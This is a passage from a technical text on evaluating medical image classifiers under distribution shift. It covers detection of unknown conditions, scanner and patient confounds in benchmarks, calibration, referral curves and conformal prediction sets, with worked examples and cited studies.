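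The two can differ widely. Suppose that higher scores mean less familiar inputs and that scores for known cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.64 then rejects 5% of known cases. If scores for unknown cases are also normally distributed, with mean 1.9 and the same standard deviation, that threshold rejects 60% of unknown cases and misses 40%, which is the first version of the measure. Rejecting 95% of unknown cases requires a threshold of about 0.25, which also rejects 40% of known cases, so the second version is 40% too.

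However, unknown conditions are often a mixed group, so their scores may vary more. If their scores have a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 1.64 still catches 60% of unknown cases and leaves the first version at 40%. But catching 95% of them requires lowering the threshold to −1.14, which rejects 87% of known cases.

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues count accepted unknowns as false positives. Gutbrod and colleagues treat unknown cases as the positive class, but describe the measure as the false positive rate when 95% of the known data is correctly classified, which suggests that known cases are the positive class. For the microscope images in the benchmark, their figures must be the share of known images that the method rejected, because the test set has 251 known images and the figure for each dataset is a multiple of 1/251. Roy and colleagues do not say which version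 they use. AUROC avoids the problem because it stays the same when the two classes are swapped and the scores are reversed.

### How many rejections are right

None of these measures gives the share of rejected patients who have an unknown condition. That share is the positive predictive value of a rejection, so it depends on u, the share of all patients who have an unknown condition. In the earlier tuberculosis example, u was 2% and about one in five rejected patients had an unknown condition. The table uses the same rejection rates, 60% for unknown conditions and 5% for known ones, and varies only u.

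| Share with an unknown condition | Unknown cases rejected, per 1,000 patients | Known cases rejected, per 1,000 patients | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 50% | 300 | 25 | 92% |

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of unknown cases than a clinic would see. In the dermatology study, unknown cases made up 44% of the test set, about twice their share of the full dataset. In the microscope benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues, the comparison sets have on average 24 times as many images as the known set. Evaluators should recalculate predictive values from such tests for a plausible value of u, as they would under label shift.

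The best threshold also depends on u. Roy and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for a wrong diagnosis, including any diagnosis given to a patient with an unknown condition, and 0.5 for rejecting a known case. On their test set, the total penalty was lowest when the model caught 92% of unknown cases. If 2% of cases were unknown, most of the penalty at such a strict threshold would come from rejecting known cases, so a looser threshold would be better.

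### Results on unseen skin conditions

The dermatology study is now mainly of historical interest because its networks are several generations old, but few later tests have split rare conditions as carefully. Using the maximum softmax probability to detect unknown conditions gave an AUROC of 0.72. Adding one "other" class, trained on the 68 rare training conditions, raised this to 0.76. Roy and colleagues then gave each of those conditions its own output and trained the model to separate rare conditions as a group from common ones, which raised the AUROC to 0.79. An ensemble of five such models reached 0.83.

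The AUROC rose from 0.73 with 17 rare conditions in the training data to 0.77 with 34 and 0.79 with all 68. The number of training cases also rose, so the improvement could come from the greater variety, the additional cases or both.

The ensemble's false positive rate was 61% at a 95% true positive rate. Depending on which group counts as positive, this means either that the model accepts 61% of patients with unknown conditions when it accepts 95% of those with known conditions, or that it must reject 61% of patients with known conditions to catch 95% of those with unknown ones. Either error rate would be unacceptable in a clinic. The AUROC was higher, at 0.89, for conditions that can kill or cause permanent harm, but that group had only 64 test cases.

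The photographs of common and rare conditions came from the same teledermatology dataset, and medical assistants took them with ordinary digital cameras, so the model is unlikely to have told the conditions apart mainly by differences in equipment. That risk is greater in tests that combine datasets.

### When the scanner changes too

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven factors that can make a medical image differ from the training data: the type of image, the body area, the view, the image quality, the acquisition and processing protocol, the class of the target and the group of patients. Of these, only a new target class is an unknown condition. If unknown cases come from another dataset, any of the other six factors may also differ, and a detector may respond to those differences rather than to the disease.

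In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detection methods that work on an already trained classifier. They arranged 14 datasets into three benchmarks, for microscope images of cells, video of gallbladder surgery and brain scans. On near unknowns, the best method, MDSEns, had an average AUROC of 0.96. The runner-up, ViM, had 0.81, and the maximum softmax probability had 0.53, little better than chance.

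The microscope benchmark is the most informative of the three, because in some of its test sets only the cell type changes and in others only the scanner. The classifier was trained on one set of breast tumour images to sort small image crops into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. The table compares crops from that set with crops from five other sets.

| Compared with | Cell type | Scanner | AUROC, MDSEns | AUROC, softmax | Original crops MDSEns rejects to catch 95% of the others |
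|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1b | Same | New | 0.99 | 0.52 | 4% |
| Set 1c | Same | New | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1% |
| Set 5 | New | Same | 0.72 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Set 7 | New | Same | 0.74 | 0.54 | 87% |
| Set 6a | New | New | 0.99 | 0.54 | 2% |

MDSEns separates the sets almost perfectly whenever the scanner changes, whether or not the cell type also changes. When only the cell type changes, its AUROC drops to between 0.72 and 0.74. To detect 95% of the new cells, it would then have to reject more than 80% of the familiar ones, which would make the method useless.

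The design of MDSEns explains this. It computes the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and combines the results. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which change with a new scanner or stain. Gutbrod and colleagues also note that MDSEns sets the weights for combining the layers using example unknowns. These came from validation portions of the near-unknown datasets, so the method had an advantage that a hospital facing a new disease would not have.

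A simpler Mahalanobis distance, computed only near the network's output, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the five near-unknown sets where the scanner or staining also changed, its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the softmax score. In the two sets where only the cell type changed, it averaged 0.58 and the softmax score 0.57. Most of the apparent advantage of distance scores on these images therefore depends on differences in how they were acquired.

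The new cell types also may not count as unknown classes. A dividing cell in a melanoma is still a dividing cell, so the classifier has a correct label for it. The result shows that detectors respond much more strongly to scanners than to tissue, but a test on a class the classifier has no label for might give different figures.

The brain-scan benchmark has no set that differs from the training data only in disease. Its near unknowns are the CT scans, and scans of strokes and tumours from other collections. ViM had an AUROC of 0.98 on these, but it had 0.99 on known diagnoses recorded with another MRI sequence or scanner. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that ViM recognises strokes or tumours as new, because it may be detecting differences in how the scans were made.

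In the surgery benchmark, the classifier was sometimes more confident on unfamiliar images than on known ones. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on known images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from pig surgery, which it had never seen. Methods that used its output scores to detect these unfamiliar images had an average AUROC of 0.34, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

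Testing the model on known conditions from the new source can reveal the scanner effect. Suppose a hospital's chest X-ray model was trained on pneumonia but not tuberculosis, and it rejects 80% of tuberculosis films from a clinic abroad. If it also rejects 75% of pneumonia films from that clinic, it is responding mostly to the clinic rather than the disease. It is better to take known and unknown conditions from the same machines, as the dermatology study in effect did. When that is impossible, evaluators should report how often the model rejects known conditions from the new source.

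### When the patients differ too

Recordings from one person resemble each other, so a model may treat a new patient's data as unfamiliar even if it was trained on that patient's condition. If the known cases in a test come from training patients and the unknown cases from new ones, a detector can score well by distinguishing training patients from new ones. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues prevent this by taking all known test cases from patients outside the training group.

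With that precaution, the seven scoring methods did poorly. On the rare seizure types, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC, 0.66, and the softmax score had 0.55. On the left-out common types, all seven methods scored between 0.54 and 0.58. The gaps between the leading methods were about as large as the variation between random splits, so the study doesn't establish which is best.

The results behind these averages differed widely between rounds. The AUROC on the same rare types reached 0.78 when the researchers left out generalised non-specific seizures, but was between 0.48 and 0.55 when they left out tonic-clonic seizures. A model's ability to recognise unfamiliar seizures evidently depends on which classes it has learned. Two of the known types are also vaguely defined, because doctors use them when a recording doesn't support a more specific label. A left-out seizure may closely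 resemble these types.

The Mahalanobis distance is less useful in practice than its AUROC of 0.66 may suggest. At a threshold that kept 95% of the model's correct classifications, it still accepted 76% of windows with rare seizure types. If it rejected only 5% of known windows at that threshold, and 2% of all windows were of unknown types, about one in eleven rejected windows would be of an unknown type.

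Bakhtiarvand and colleagues checked whether the results differed for patients who were new to the model. Some patients had more than one seizure type, so the model had sometimes been trained on other seizures from the patients with the left-out type. When generalised non-specific seizures were left out, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.60 for new patients and 0.51 for familiar ones. For focal non-specific seizures, it was 0.53 in both groups. The other two types had only three to five familiar patients each, too few to compare.

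The researchers conclude that part of the 0.60 may reflect new patients rather than a new seizure type. But the known seizures in the test also came from new patients, so patient novelty alone can't separate known and unknown seizures. The 0.51 may be the distorted figure, because the model could classify a familiar patient's recordings as known even during an unfamiliar seizure.

The patients may also differ in other ways. Absence seizures, for example, mostly affect children, and Hong and colleagues cite a child's chest X-ray as an image that is unfamiliar to a model trained on adults. Matching the groups by age and hospital would reduce such differences. The rare group also has only 17 patients, so a few unusual recordings could change the result, and only adding patients would solve this problem.

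Per-window results also don't show how rejections are distributed across patients. At a threshold that rejected 10% of known windows, most patients with a left-out seizure type had almost none of their windows rejected, while a few had many rejected. Hospitals make decisions about patients, so evaluators should also report how many patients with an unknown condition the model would flag at least once, and how many patients without one it would flag.

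### Should the model accept a known disease from a new scanner?

The argument for accepting a shifted input is based on the classifier's purpose. Hong and colleagues adopt the view that a shift should count only if it affects a factor of interest. A model that identifies objects shouldn't reject a familiar object because the background is new, and a model that looks for pneumonia shouldn't reject an image because it is slightly greyer.

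Suppose a new scanner takes 30% of the films in the tuberculosis example, and the detector rejects 95% of them, whatever they show. On the remaining films, it still rejects 60% of tuberculosis cases and 5% of other films. Doctors would have to review about 327 films per 1,000 patients, of which 14 would show tuberculosis, and they would soon learn to ignore the detector's warnings.

Gutbrod and colleagues argue that flagging unfamiliar inputs is more useful than trying to make a model work everywhere, because medical datasets are often small and developers may have no data to fix a model that fails on a new scanner. The cancers missed on the Philips device in the Swiss mammography study support this view. But score alignment largely repaired the breast-screening model whose threshold drifted on new scanners, so rejecting all patients imaged on those scanners would have wasted a usable model.

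Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag familiar classes that appear in a new style. Gutbrod and colleagues extend OpenOOD, a collection of everyday photographs. They report that a later version of OpenOOD groups such images with the known data, so a detector loses points for flagging them. They prefer to measure detection and the classifier's accuracy separately.

In the surgery videos, the instrument is still clearly visible in frames with moderate smoke, and the smoke is often in a part of the picture that the classifier ignores. Many detectors don't flag these frames. This is correct if a detector should flag only conditions that cause the classifier to make errors, but a failure if it should flag every unfamiliar condition. Detectors should be judged by whether the classifier still names the instrument correctly in the frames they leave unflagged.

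The same applies to a new scanner. If tests on known diseases show that the model works on the scanner's images, the model should accept them. If not, the hospital should stop using the model on that scanner until someone has adjusted it. The hospital normally knows which machine took an image, so it doesn't need a detector for this, and the rejection threshold can be set for unfamiliar diseases alone. Flagging still makes sense for changes that nobody records, such as a faulty detector plate or an unannounced software update. Reporting the rejection rate for unknown diseases separately from the rate for known diseases on new equipment makes the results useful both to readers who want to flag only unfamiliar diseases and to those who also want to flag equipment changes.

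### Naming a finding that had no training labels

Some tests with "unseen" classes measure whether a model can identify named findings without supervised training on them, rather than whether it can recognise that a condition is unknown. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which, for the second task, teams had to identify six findings on chest X-rays, among them scoliosis, goitre and enlarged lymph nodes. The rules barred supervised training on images with these findings, but teams could use the findings' names, written descriptions and image-text models trained elsewhere.

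An open-set model has to detect when a condition is not on its list, whereas these models receive the extended list and have to pick from it. Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, so a program that rejected every image as unfamiliar would never have been wrong. The competition therefore provides no evidence about how well the models reject unfamiliar conditions.

The main measure was mean average precision, which averages the precision over each finding's ranked list of images and then over the findings. The *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports best scores of 0.43 on the six unseen findings and 0.59 on 30 findings with training labels. One team, whose image-text model the previous section described, won both tasks. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the unseen findings and 0.93 on the other 30.

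Average precision depends on how common each finding is, so the first comparison understates the difference. Entries that performed at chance level (an AUROC of about 0.5) had an average precision of 0.17 on the unseen findings and 0.06 on the 30 known ones. The winner's average precision was about ten times the chance level on the known findings and two and a half times on the unseen ones.

A fixed threshold also gave a misleading result. With a cut-off of 0.5 for every finding, the winner had an F1 of 0.12 on the unseen findings, while three entries at chance level had 0.23, which is about what a program would get by reporting all six findings on every image.

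The source of the images affected the scores here too, with all teams doing better on 79 images from an outside collection than on 305 from the archive that supplied the training data. Dong and colleagues don't take this as a sign that the models transfer well. Scoliosis appeared in 80% of the archive's test images but 35% of the outside ones. The organisers also selected the outside images for these findings and kept only those that radiologists confirmed, which probably favoured clear examples.

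## Confidence scores and prediction sets under the three conditions

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the diagnosis it ranks first. If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. The earlier example of hazy and clear films shows how each kind of change affects that equality. The model gives "no pneumonia" a probability of 0.60 for hazy films and 0.975 for clear ones. Here, "no pneumonia" means healthy lungs, so a patient with tuberculosis has no correct label.

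| Per 1,000 patients | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Development, 200 hazy films | 0.90 | 90% |
| Covariate shift, 400 hazy films | 0.825 | 82.5% |
| Label shift, 175 pneumonia cases, old scores | 0.88 | 82.5% |
| Label shift, 175 pneumonia cases, corrected scores | 0.855 | 85.5% |
| 50 patients with tuberculosis, all with hazy films, among 950 from the old mix | 0.885 | 85.5% |

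Under covariate shift, the model's average confidence falls by exactly as much as its accuracy, without any adjustment to the model. Confidence falls because hazy films, which always received lower confidence scores, have become more common.

Under label shift, the model's ranking of films by risk still holds, but its probabilities reflect the prevalence of pneumonia in the training data. Correcting the prior odds raises the probability of pneumonia for a hazy film to 56%, making it the top-ranked diagnosis. After the correction, the model's confidence matches its accuracy again.

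No such correction exists for the patients with tuberculosis. The model assigns 60% confidence to a wrong answer for each of them, and any confidence above zero would be too high. It should abstain on these 50 films. Lowering its confidence on all hazy films would not solve the problem, because 190 other patients have hazy films and a condition the model was trained to recognize.

### When calibration survives a change of inputs

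The model in the table is exactly right about each type of film. Real models give the same score to films with different true risks, and Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the condition under which their calibration survives covariate shift. Write S for the score. Calibration stays as it was if and only if, for every score s,

E_dev[P(Y = 1|X) | S = s] = E_dep[P(Y = 1|X) | S = s].

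A model calibrated in one population stays calibrated in another only if patients with the same score have the same average true risk in both. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.60 to two kinds of film, one with a true risk of 80% and the other with 40%. If the two kinds are equally common, the average risk is 60% and the score is right on average. If the second kind becomes three times as common as the first, the average risk drops to 50% and the score is too high. If both kinds double in number, the average risk stays at 60%.

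The condition is weaker than requiring the same mix of inputs everywhere, but it preserves bad calibration as well as good calibration. In the paper's example, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a true chance of 50% both before and after the shift.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tests how well calibration methods work. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical: breast density on mammograms, chest X-rays, diabetic retinopathy and microscope images of tissue. They measured the Brier score and the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

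The most effective adjustment for a single network was to add a small number of unrelated images, photographs of textures, when fitting the calibration. About one texture for every ten development images worked well. This improved calibration on the shifted test sets for all eight tasks, but on several of them, including the chest X-rays, it made calibration worse on images from the original source. A likely explanation is that the textures lower confidence more or less everywhere, regardless of accuracy, which helps when accuracy has fallen but makes calibration worse when it hasn't.

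Averaging several networks improved calibration on both kinds of test set. The textures often worsened calibration in these ensembles, and calibrating each network before averaging gave the best results under shift. Networks that started from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad image collections) were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

These results are weaker evidence about pure covariate shift than one would expect from the number of models. The mammograms differ from the development data mainly in scanner and the microscope images mainly in staining, but the chest X-ray and retinal test sets also differ in population and prevalence. Affine scaling is the better remedy for differences in prevalence.

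### Accuracy against referral

A hospital can use confidence to decide which patients a doctor should assess instead of the model. A referral curve shows how well this works:

1. Rank the test patients by the model's confidence.
2. Refer the least confident share, τ, to a doctor.
3. Measure the model's accuracy, or its AUROC, on the patients who remain.
4. Repeat for other values of τ and plot the results.

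The curve rises if the model is less confident where it makes mistakes. Random referral gives a flat curve. A falling curve means the model refers patients it would have diagnosed correctly and keeps those it misdiagnoses.

Band, Rudner and colleagues built such curves for two shifts in the RETINA benchmark, presented in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021). The models classify retinal photographs by whether they show sight-threatening retinopathy, defined as moderate disease or worse. For the country shift, the researchers trained the models on 35,126 American images and tested them on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. The table gives AUROCs for four of the methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and variational inference gives each weight a distribution instead of a single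 value.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

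Without referral, all four methods have a higher AUROC in India than in the United States, which would reassure a hospital that checked only this figure. Referral makes three of them much worse in India. The exception is the method that did worst on the American images, so the American results were a poor guide to which method to choose.

The ordinary network's accuracy in India barely changed, from 86% with no referral to 85% with 70% of images referred. An accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.55 are possible together only if one class is fairly rare among the remaining images and the network misclassifies much of that class with high confidence.

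Prevalence may be part of the reason. About 20% of the American images show sight-threatening disease, against 41% of the Indian ones. Label shift preserves the ranking of patients by risk but not by confidence, because confidence depends on how far a score is from 0.50. For example, if two patients have scores of 0.10 and 0.80, the model is 90% confident that the first is healthy and 80% confident that the second is ill, so it would refer the second one first. Correcting for the Indian prevalence changes the scores to 0.24 and 0.92, so the model would be less confident about the first patient and refer that one first. Band and colleagues found that class proportions don't explain the higher AUROC in India, as expected, but class proportions could still affect referral.

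For the severity shift, the researchers removed all images of severe and proliferative disease from the training set and tested on 3,524 images of only those two grades. This shift lies between covariate shift and an unknown class, because the training set contained no such images but "sight-threatening" is still their correct label. If the classes were the original five grades, the same images would belong to unknown classes and every prediction would be wrong.

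Here accuracy rose as the models referred more images. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the images, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. The result is encouraging but limited, because every test image shows disease. Accuracy is therefore the same as sensitivity, and a program that called every eye diseased would score 100% with no referrals. Some methods also missed severe cases with high confidence, so those patients would not be referred to a doctor.

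### One curve, three causes

A single referral curve for a mixed test set can hide the reason for a failure. In three invented hospitals, each with 1,000 patients, the model's accuracy is 88.2% with no referral and 94.8% after half the patients are referred to a doctor. Difficult films have become more common at the first hospital, an outbreak has made pneumonia more common at the second, and 20 patients at the third have tuberculosis.

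| Errors before referral → after referring half | More difficult films | Outbreak, old scores | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia missed | 30 → 6 | 95 → 22 | 22 → 2 |
| Pneumonia wrongly diagnosed | 88 → 20 | 23 → 4 | 76 → 8 |
| Tuberculosis given a known label | 0 | 0 | 20 → 16 |
| All errors | 118 → 26 | 118 → 26 | 118 → 26 |

The pooled curve looks good at all three hospitals. At the first, referral works as intended. The second should correct its scores for the new prevalence before it refers anyone. At the third, referral works well for the known conditions but hardly at all for tuberculosis, since 16 of the 20 patients with it keep a wrong diagnosis.

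Separate curves would reveal this except for patients with an unknown condition, among whom accuracy is 0% at every referral rate. For those patients, evaluators should instead plot the share that the model retains.

### Unusual patients in intensive care

A model's confidence can also fail to drop for patients unlike any in the training data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, documented this early with small networks that predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, a Boston database, and 38,072 from eICU. They left one group of patients out of training at a time, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted as emergencies, and checked whether the model was less certain about that group.

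No method reliably identified any of the patient groups except newborns, who differed most from the other patients. Simple models of the data's density also failed, though less badly than the other methods.

In another test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and most of the networks became more confident as the factor increased. This happens because a classifier's confidence grows with distance from its decision boundary, even at values that no real patient has ever had. For example, in a one-variable model whose logit is half the standardised measurement, a value of 2 gives a probability of 0.73. If that value is mistakenly recorded as 20, the probability rises to 0.99995.

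None of these groups is an unknown class as defined here, because every patient either dies or survives. Failing to flag them matters only when the predictions are also worse. For emergency admissions, the AUROC for predicting death was between 0.71 and 0.74, against about 0.85 for most of the neural networks on ordinary test patients, yet the uncertainty scores were barely better than chance at identifying the group. Density models could tell patients from the two databases apart, but mortality prediction transferred well between them, so a hospital would have gained little by rejecting every patient from the other database.

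### A good detector can be a poor reason to abstain

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) examined this difference directly in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, a Danish study of fetal ultrasound. The main classifier identifies the body part shown (abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest). The researchers also trained networks on the same images to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's body mass index group. The four tasks, eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five repetitions produced 160 models.

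They then compared how well each classifier's uncertainty reveals an unusual image. When the images showed the same four views but came from another site, or from simpler scanners in African clinics, the scanner classifier was clearly the best detector. For images of other body parts from the Danish collection, which are unknown classes, the main classifier was best by far. For other body parts in an outside collection, the scanner classifier was again best, but only slightly, probably because some of those images came from different probes or protocols, the same scanner effect seen in the open-set benchmarks.

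Next, the researchers let the main classifier abstain on the most uncertain images and measured its accuracy on the rest, across the whole range of thresholds. This time, the main classifier's own uncertainty generally worked better than the scanner classifier's on both sets of images from elsewhere. The scanner classifier can detect that an image comes from elsewhere, but not whether the main classifier can classify it correctly.

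Wong and colleagues conclude that systems for monitoring changes in the data and systems for referring patients need different tests. Their abstention test covered only known views. The two aims coincide for an unknown class, because the classifier always misclassifies an image that belongs to no known class.

### Conformal prediction sets

A model can output a set of diagnoses instead of one diagnosis with a probability. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier's output and guarantees how often they contain the right diagnosis. The usual version needs a calibration sample of patients who have known diagnoses and weren't in the training data.

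Suppose the sample has nine patients and the set should contain the true diagnosis 80% of the time:

1. For each of the nine, record the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. Say these are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10.
2. Multiply the target by the sample size plus one, which gives 0.80 × 10 = 8, and take the eighth-largest value, 0.35, as the threshold.
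3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.35.

A patient with predicted probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.40 for heart failure and 0.05 for healthy lungs gets the prediction set {pneumonia, heart failure}, while a patient with 0.90 for pneumonia gets {pneumonia}.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the probability the model gives to their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It is above the threshold in eight of those places. The argument doesn't require calibrated probabilities or even a good model, although a poor model produces large sets.

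The 80% coverage is an average over patients. Prediction sets can include the correct label for nearly everyone under 65 and for far fewer older people, so overall coverage can fall below 80% if a shift increases the proportion of older patients.

### Restoring coverage under covariate shift

In the example with two age groups, if the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 96% of patients under 65 and 76% of older patients, overall coverage is 90% when 70% of patients are under 65. When that share falls to 30%, overall coverage drops to 82%, even though coverage within each age group is unchanged.

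The hospital corrects this with importance weights. It counts each older calibration patient as 2.33 patients and each younger one as 0.43, then lowers the threshold until weighted coverage returns to 90%. The prediction sets grow and might now cover 99% of younger patients and 86% of older ones.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, achieve the same by randomly discarding calibration cases, keeping each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the age example, this keeps all 300 older patients and about 129 of the 700 younger ones, which gives the new age mix but leaves only about 429 of the 1,000 cases. They also aim for a stricter guarantee. Ordinary conformal coverage holds on average over the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, whereas theirs must hold for nearly every such sample.

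Nobody knows the true weights for images, so Park and colleagues estimate a range for each weight and choose the threshold for the worst case within those ranges. They tested this on pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, with a model trained on all six and deployed on one. They allowed the sets to miss the true label 10% of the time. "Estimated weights" in the table refers to an earlier conformal method that treats the estimates as exact.

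| Deployed on | No weights: error, set size | Estimated weights: error, set size | Ranges of weights: error, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.9%, 9.5 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9%, 5.9 | 9.7%, 3.8 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 7.8%, 216.4 |

Without weights, the sets missed the true label in more than a third of the infographics. Estimated weights removed most of the excess error, but error still exceeded the limit for sketches and infographics. The ranges kept every error rate below 10%, but the hospital would get larger sets even when nothing had shifted, with the average growing from 10.5 labels to 17.0.

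A prediction set of 216 labels out of 345 is also of little use. The underlying classifier was wrong on 71% of the infographics. Weighting can make a set reflect that error rate, but it cannot improve the classifier.

### Restoring coverage under label shift

Under label shift, coverage within each diagnosis stays the same, but overall coverage changes with prevalence. If the prediction sets cover 92% of healthy patients and 72% of those with pneumonia, overall coverage is 90% when pneumonia prevalence is 10% and 86% when it is 30%. Here the weights are one number per diagnosis, which the hospital can estimate with the confusion-matrix method.

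These estimates are uncertain too. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2023) put a confidence interval around every entry of the matrix and every output frequency. They carry the intervals through the equations step by step to get a range for each weight, and again choose the threshold for the worst case.

One test of the method used images with exactly one of six findings from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of about 112,000 chest X-rays. Resampling raised the share of one finding from 4.5% to 44.5% of images and lowered each of the others from 19.1% to 11.1%. The prediction sets were allowed to miss the true finding up to 30% of the time. Sets built without correcting for the shift exceeded this limit. Sets built from the ranges of weights stayed within it, and were smaller than those from a cruder method that uses the largest weight for every patient.

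The experiment shows that the correction works on X-rays when P(X|Y) is fixed by design, but not that the prediction sets are ready for a clinic. Few doctors would accept a list that may omit the true finding in three patients out of ten. Si and colleagues also excluded patients with several findings, who are common in hospitals. The method also needs plenty of data. On a dataset of everyday photographs with only a slight shift, its prediction sets were about as large as the cruder method's.

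A simpler option than weighting is to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, so that the sets cover 90% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without. Coverage then stays at 90% whatever the prevalence, as long as the films within each diagnosis look the same. In a comparison by Si and colleagues on heart-disease data, this approach roughly kept to the error limit but gave larger sets. It also requires enough calibration patients with each diagnosis, which is difficult when a diagnosis is rare. For a pneumonia model with two or three common classes, avoiding the need to estimate the new prevalence seems worth the larger sets.

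### Sets that can include "none of these"

No weighting helps a patient whose diagnosis isn't among the known labels, because the prediction set can contain only those labels. If 2% of patients have tuberculosis and the sets cover 90% of the others, overall coverage is 88.2%. That small drop is easy to overlook, but coverage among the patients with tuberculosis is zero. Their sets may also show no sign of uncertainty. The first tuberculosis film in the earlier table of scores had a softmax probability of 0.98 for pneumonia, so its set would be {pneumonia}, the same as for a typical pneumonia case.

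Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove general bounds on coverage when some diagnoses are new. If the target coverage is 1 − α and the next patient has a new diagnosis with probability u, coverage can fall as low as 1 − α − u and can never exceed 1 − u. To address this, they add a "joker" label that stands for every diagnosis not yet seen.

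A joker in every set would be safe but useless, so the method tests for each patient whether a new diagnosis is plausible. It borrows an idea from ecology, where the number of species seen exactly once indicates how many remain undiscovered. If M₁ diagnoses occur exactly once among n patients, the p-value for "this patient's diagnosis is new" is

(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1).

In an archive of 999 skin patients where 29 diagnoses occur exactly once, the p-value for the hypothesis that the next patient has a new diagnosis is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3%. If the developers allow a 2% chance of wrongly leaving out the "joker", the label that stands for any new diagnosis, they can't rule out a new diagnosis because 3% is above that limit. They must then include the joker in every patient's prediction set.

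Using the patient's image improves the test. The method scores how closely each image resembles the common diagnoses, then counts only the one-off cases that score at least as high as the new patient. With four such cases, the p-value is 5/1,000 and the joker can be left out of the set, but with 24 it is 25/1,000 and the joker is included. A second test can remove all the known labels when the evidence for a new diagnosis is strong. The error rates allowed for the two tests and the ordinary set add up to α. Xie and colleagues use the data to choose how to divide α among the three, and acknowledge that this may in theory invalidate the guarantee.

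The method suits long lists with many rare conditions, such as the dermatology archive. It is of almost no use for the three-class chest X-ray model. With thousands of patients in every class, M₁ is zero and the p-value is close to zero, so the joker would almost never appear. The guarantee also assumes that old and new patients come from the same population, in which the rare diagnoses were already present. A disease that first appears after the archive closed violates that assumption, so the hospital still depends on a rejection threshold for such a disease.

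## Working out which change has occurred

The pneumonia model raises 180 alerts per 1,000 patients in its development population. Suppose it now raises 260 per 1,000 in three hospital wards, for a different reason in each. An outbreak has doubled the number of pneumonia patients in the first ward. In the second, pneumonia is no more common than before, but more of the patients without it have X-rays that resemble it. In the third, 100 of the 1,000 patients have a lung disease that the training data did not include, and the model flags 90 of them as pneumonia.

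| Per 1,000 patients | Outbreak | Look-alike films | New disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for patients with pneumonia | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Alerts for patients with neither disease | 80 | 170 | 80 |
| Alerts for patients with the new disease | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| All alerts | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 35% | 35% |
| True prevalence of pneumonia | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Estimated prevalence | 20% | 20% | 20% |

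The confusion-matrix estimator uses only the total number of alerts, so it estimates a prevalence of 20% in every ward, which is right only for the outbreak ward. Correcting the prior odds everywhere would multiply each patient's odds of pneumonia by 2.25, raising a score of 0.50 to 0.69. This would be appropriate in the outbreak ward, but in the other two, where only 35% of alerts are correct, compared with 50% in development, it would add more false alerts. Aligning the scores would suppress the extra alerts in every ward, including some correct ones in the outbreak ward.

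Films that look like pneumonia in patients who don't have it can also have more than one cause. If 80 patients with heart failure have replaced 80 with clear lungs, and neither group ever has pneumonia, the ward has a covariate shift. If a new scanner has instead made healthy lungs look greyer, the ward has an acquisition shift, but the number of alerts is the same.

### What unlabelled films leave open

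Confirmed diagnoses often arrive late, so a hospital would like to identify the change from the films and the model's outputs alone. Without further assumptions it can't, for the following reasons:

1. Unlabelled films show p_dep(x), the frequency of each kind of film among the new patients.
2. The joint distribution is p_dep(x) multiplied by P_dep(Y|X = x). For any kind of film, the second factor could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the first, so the films place no limit on it.
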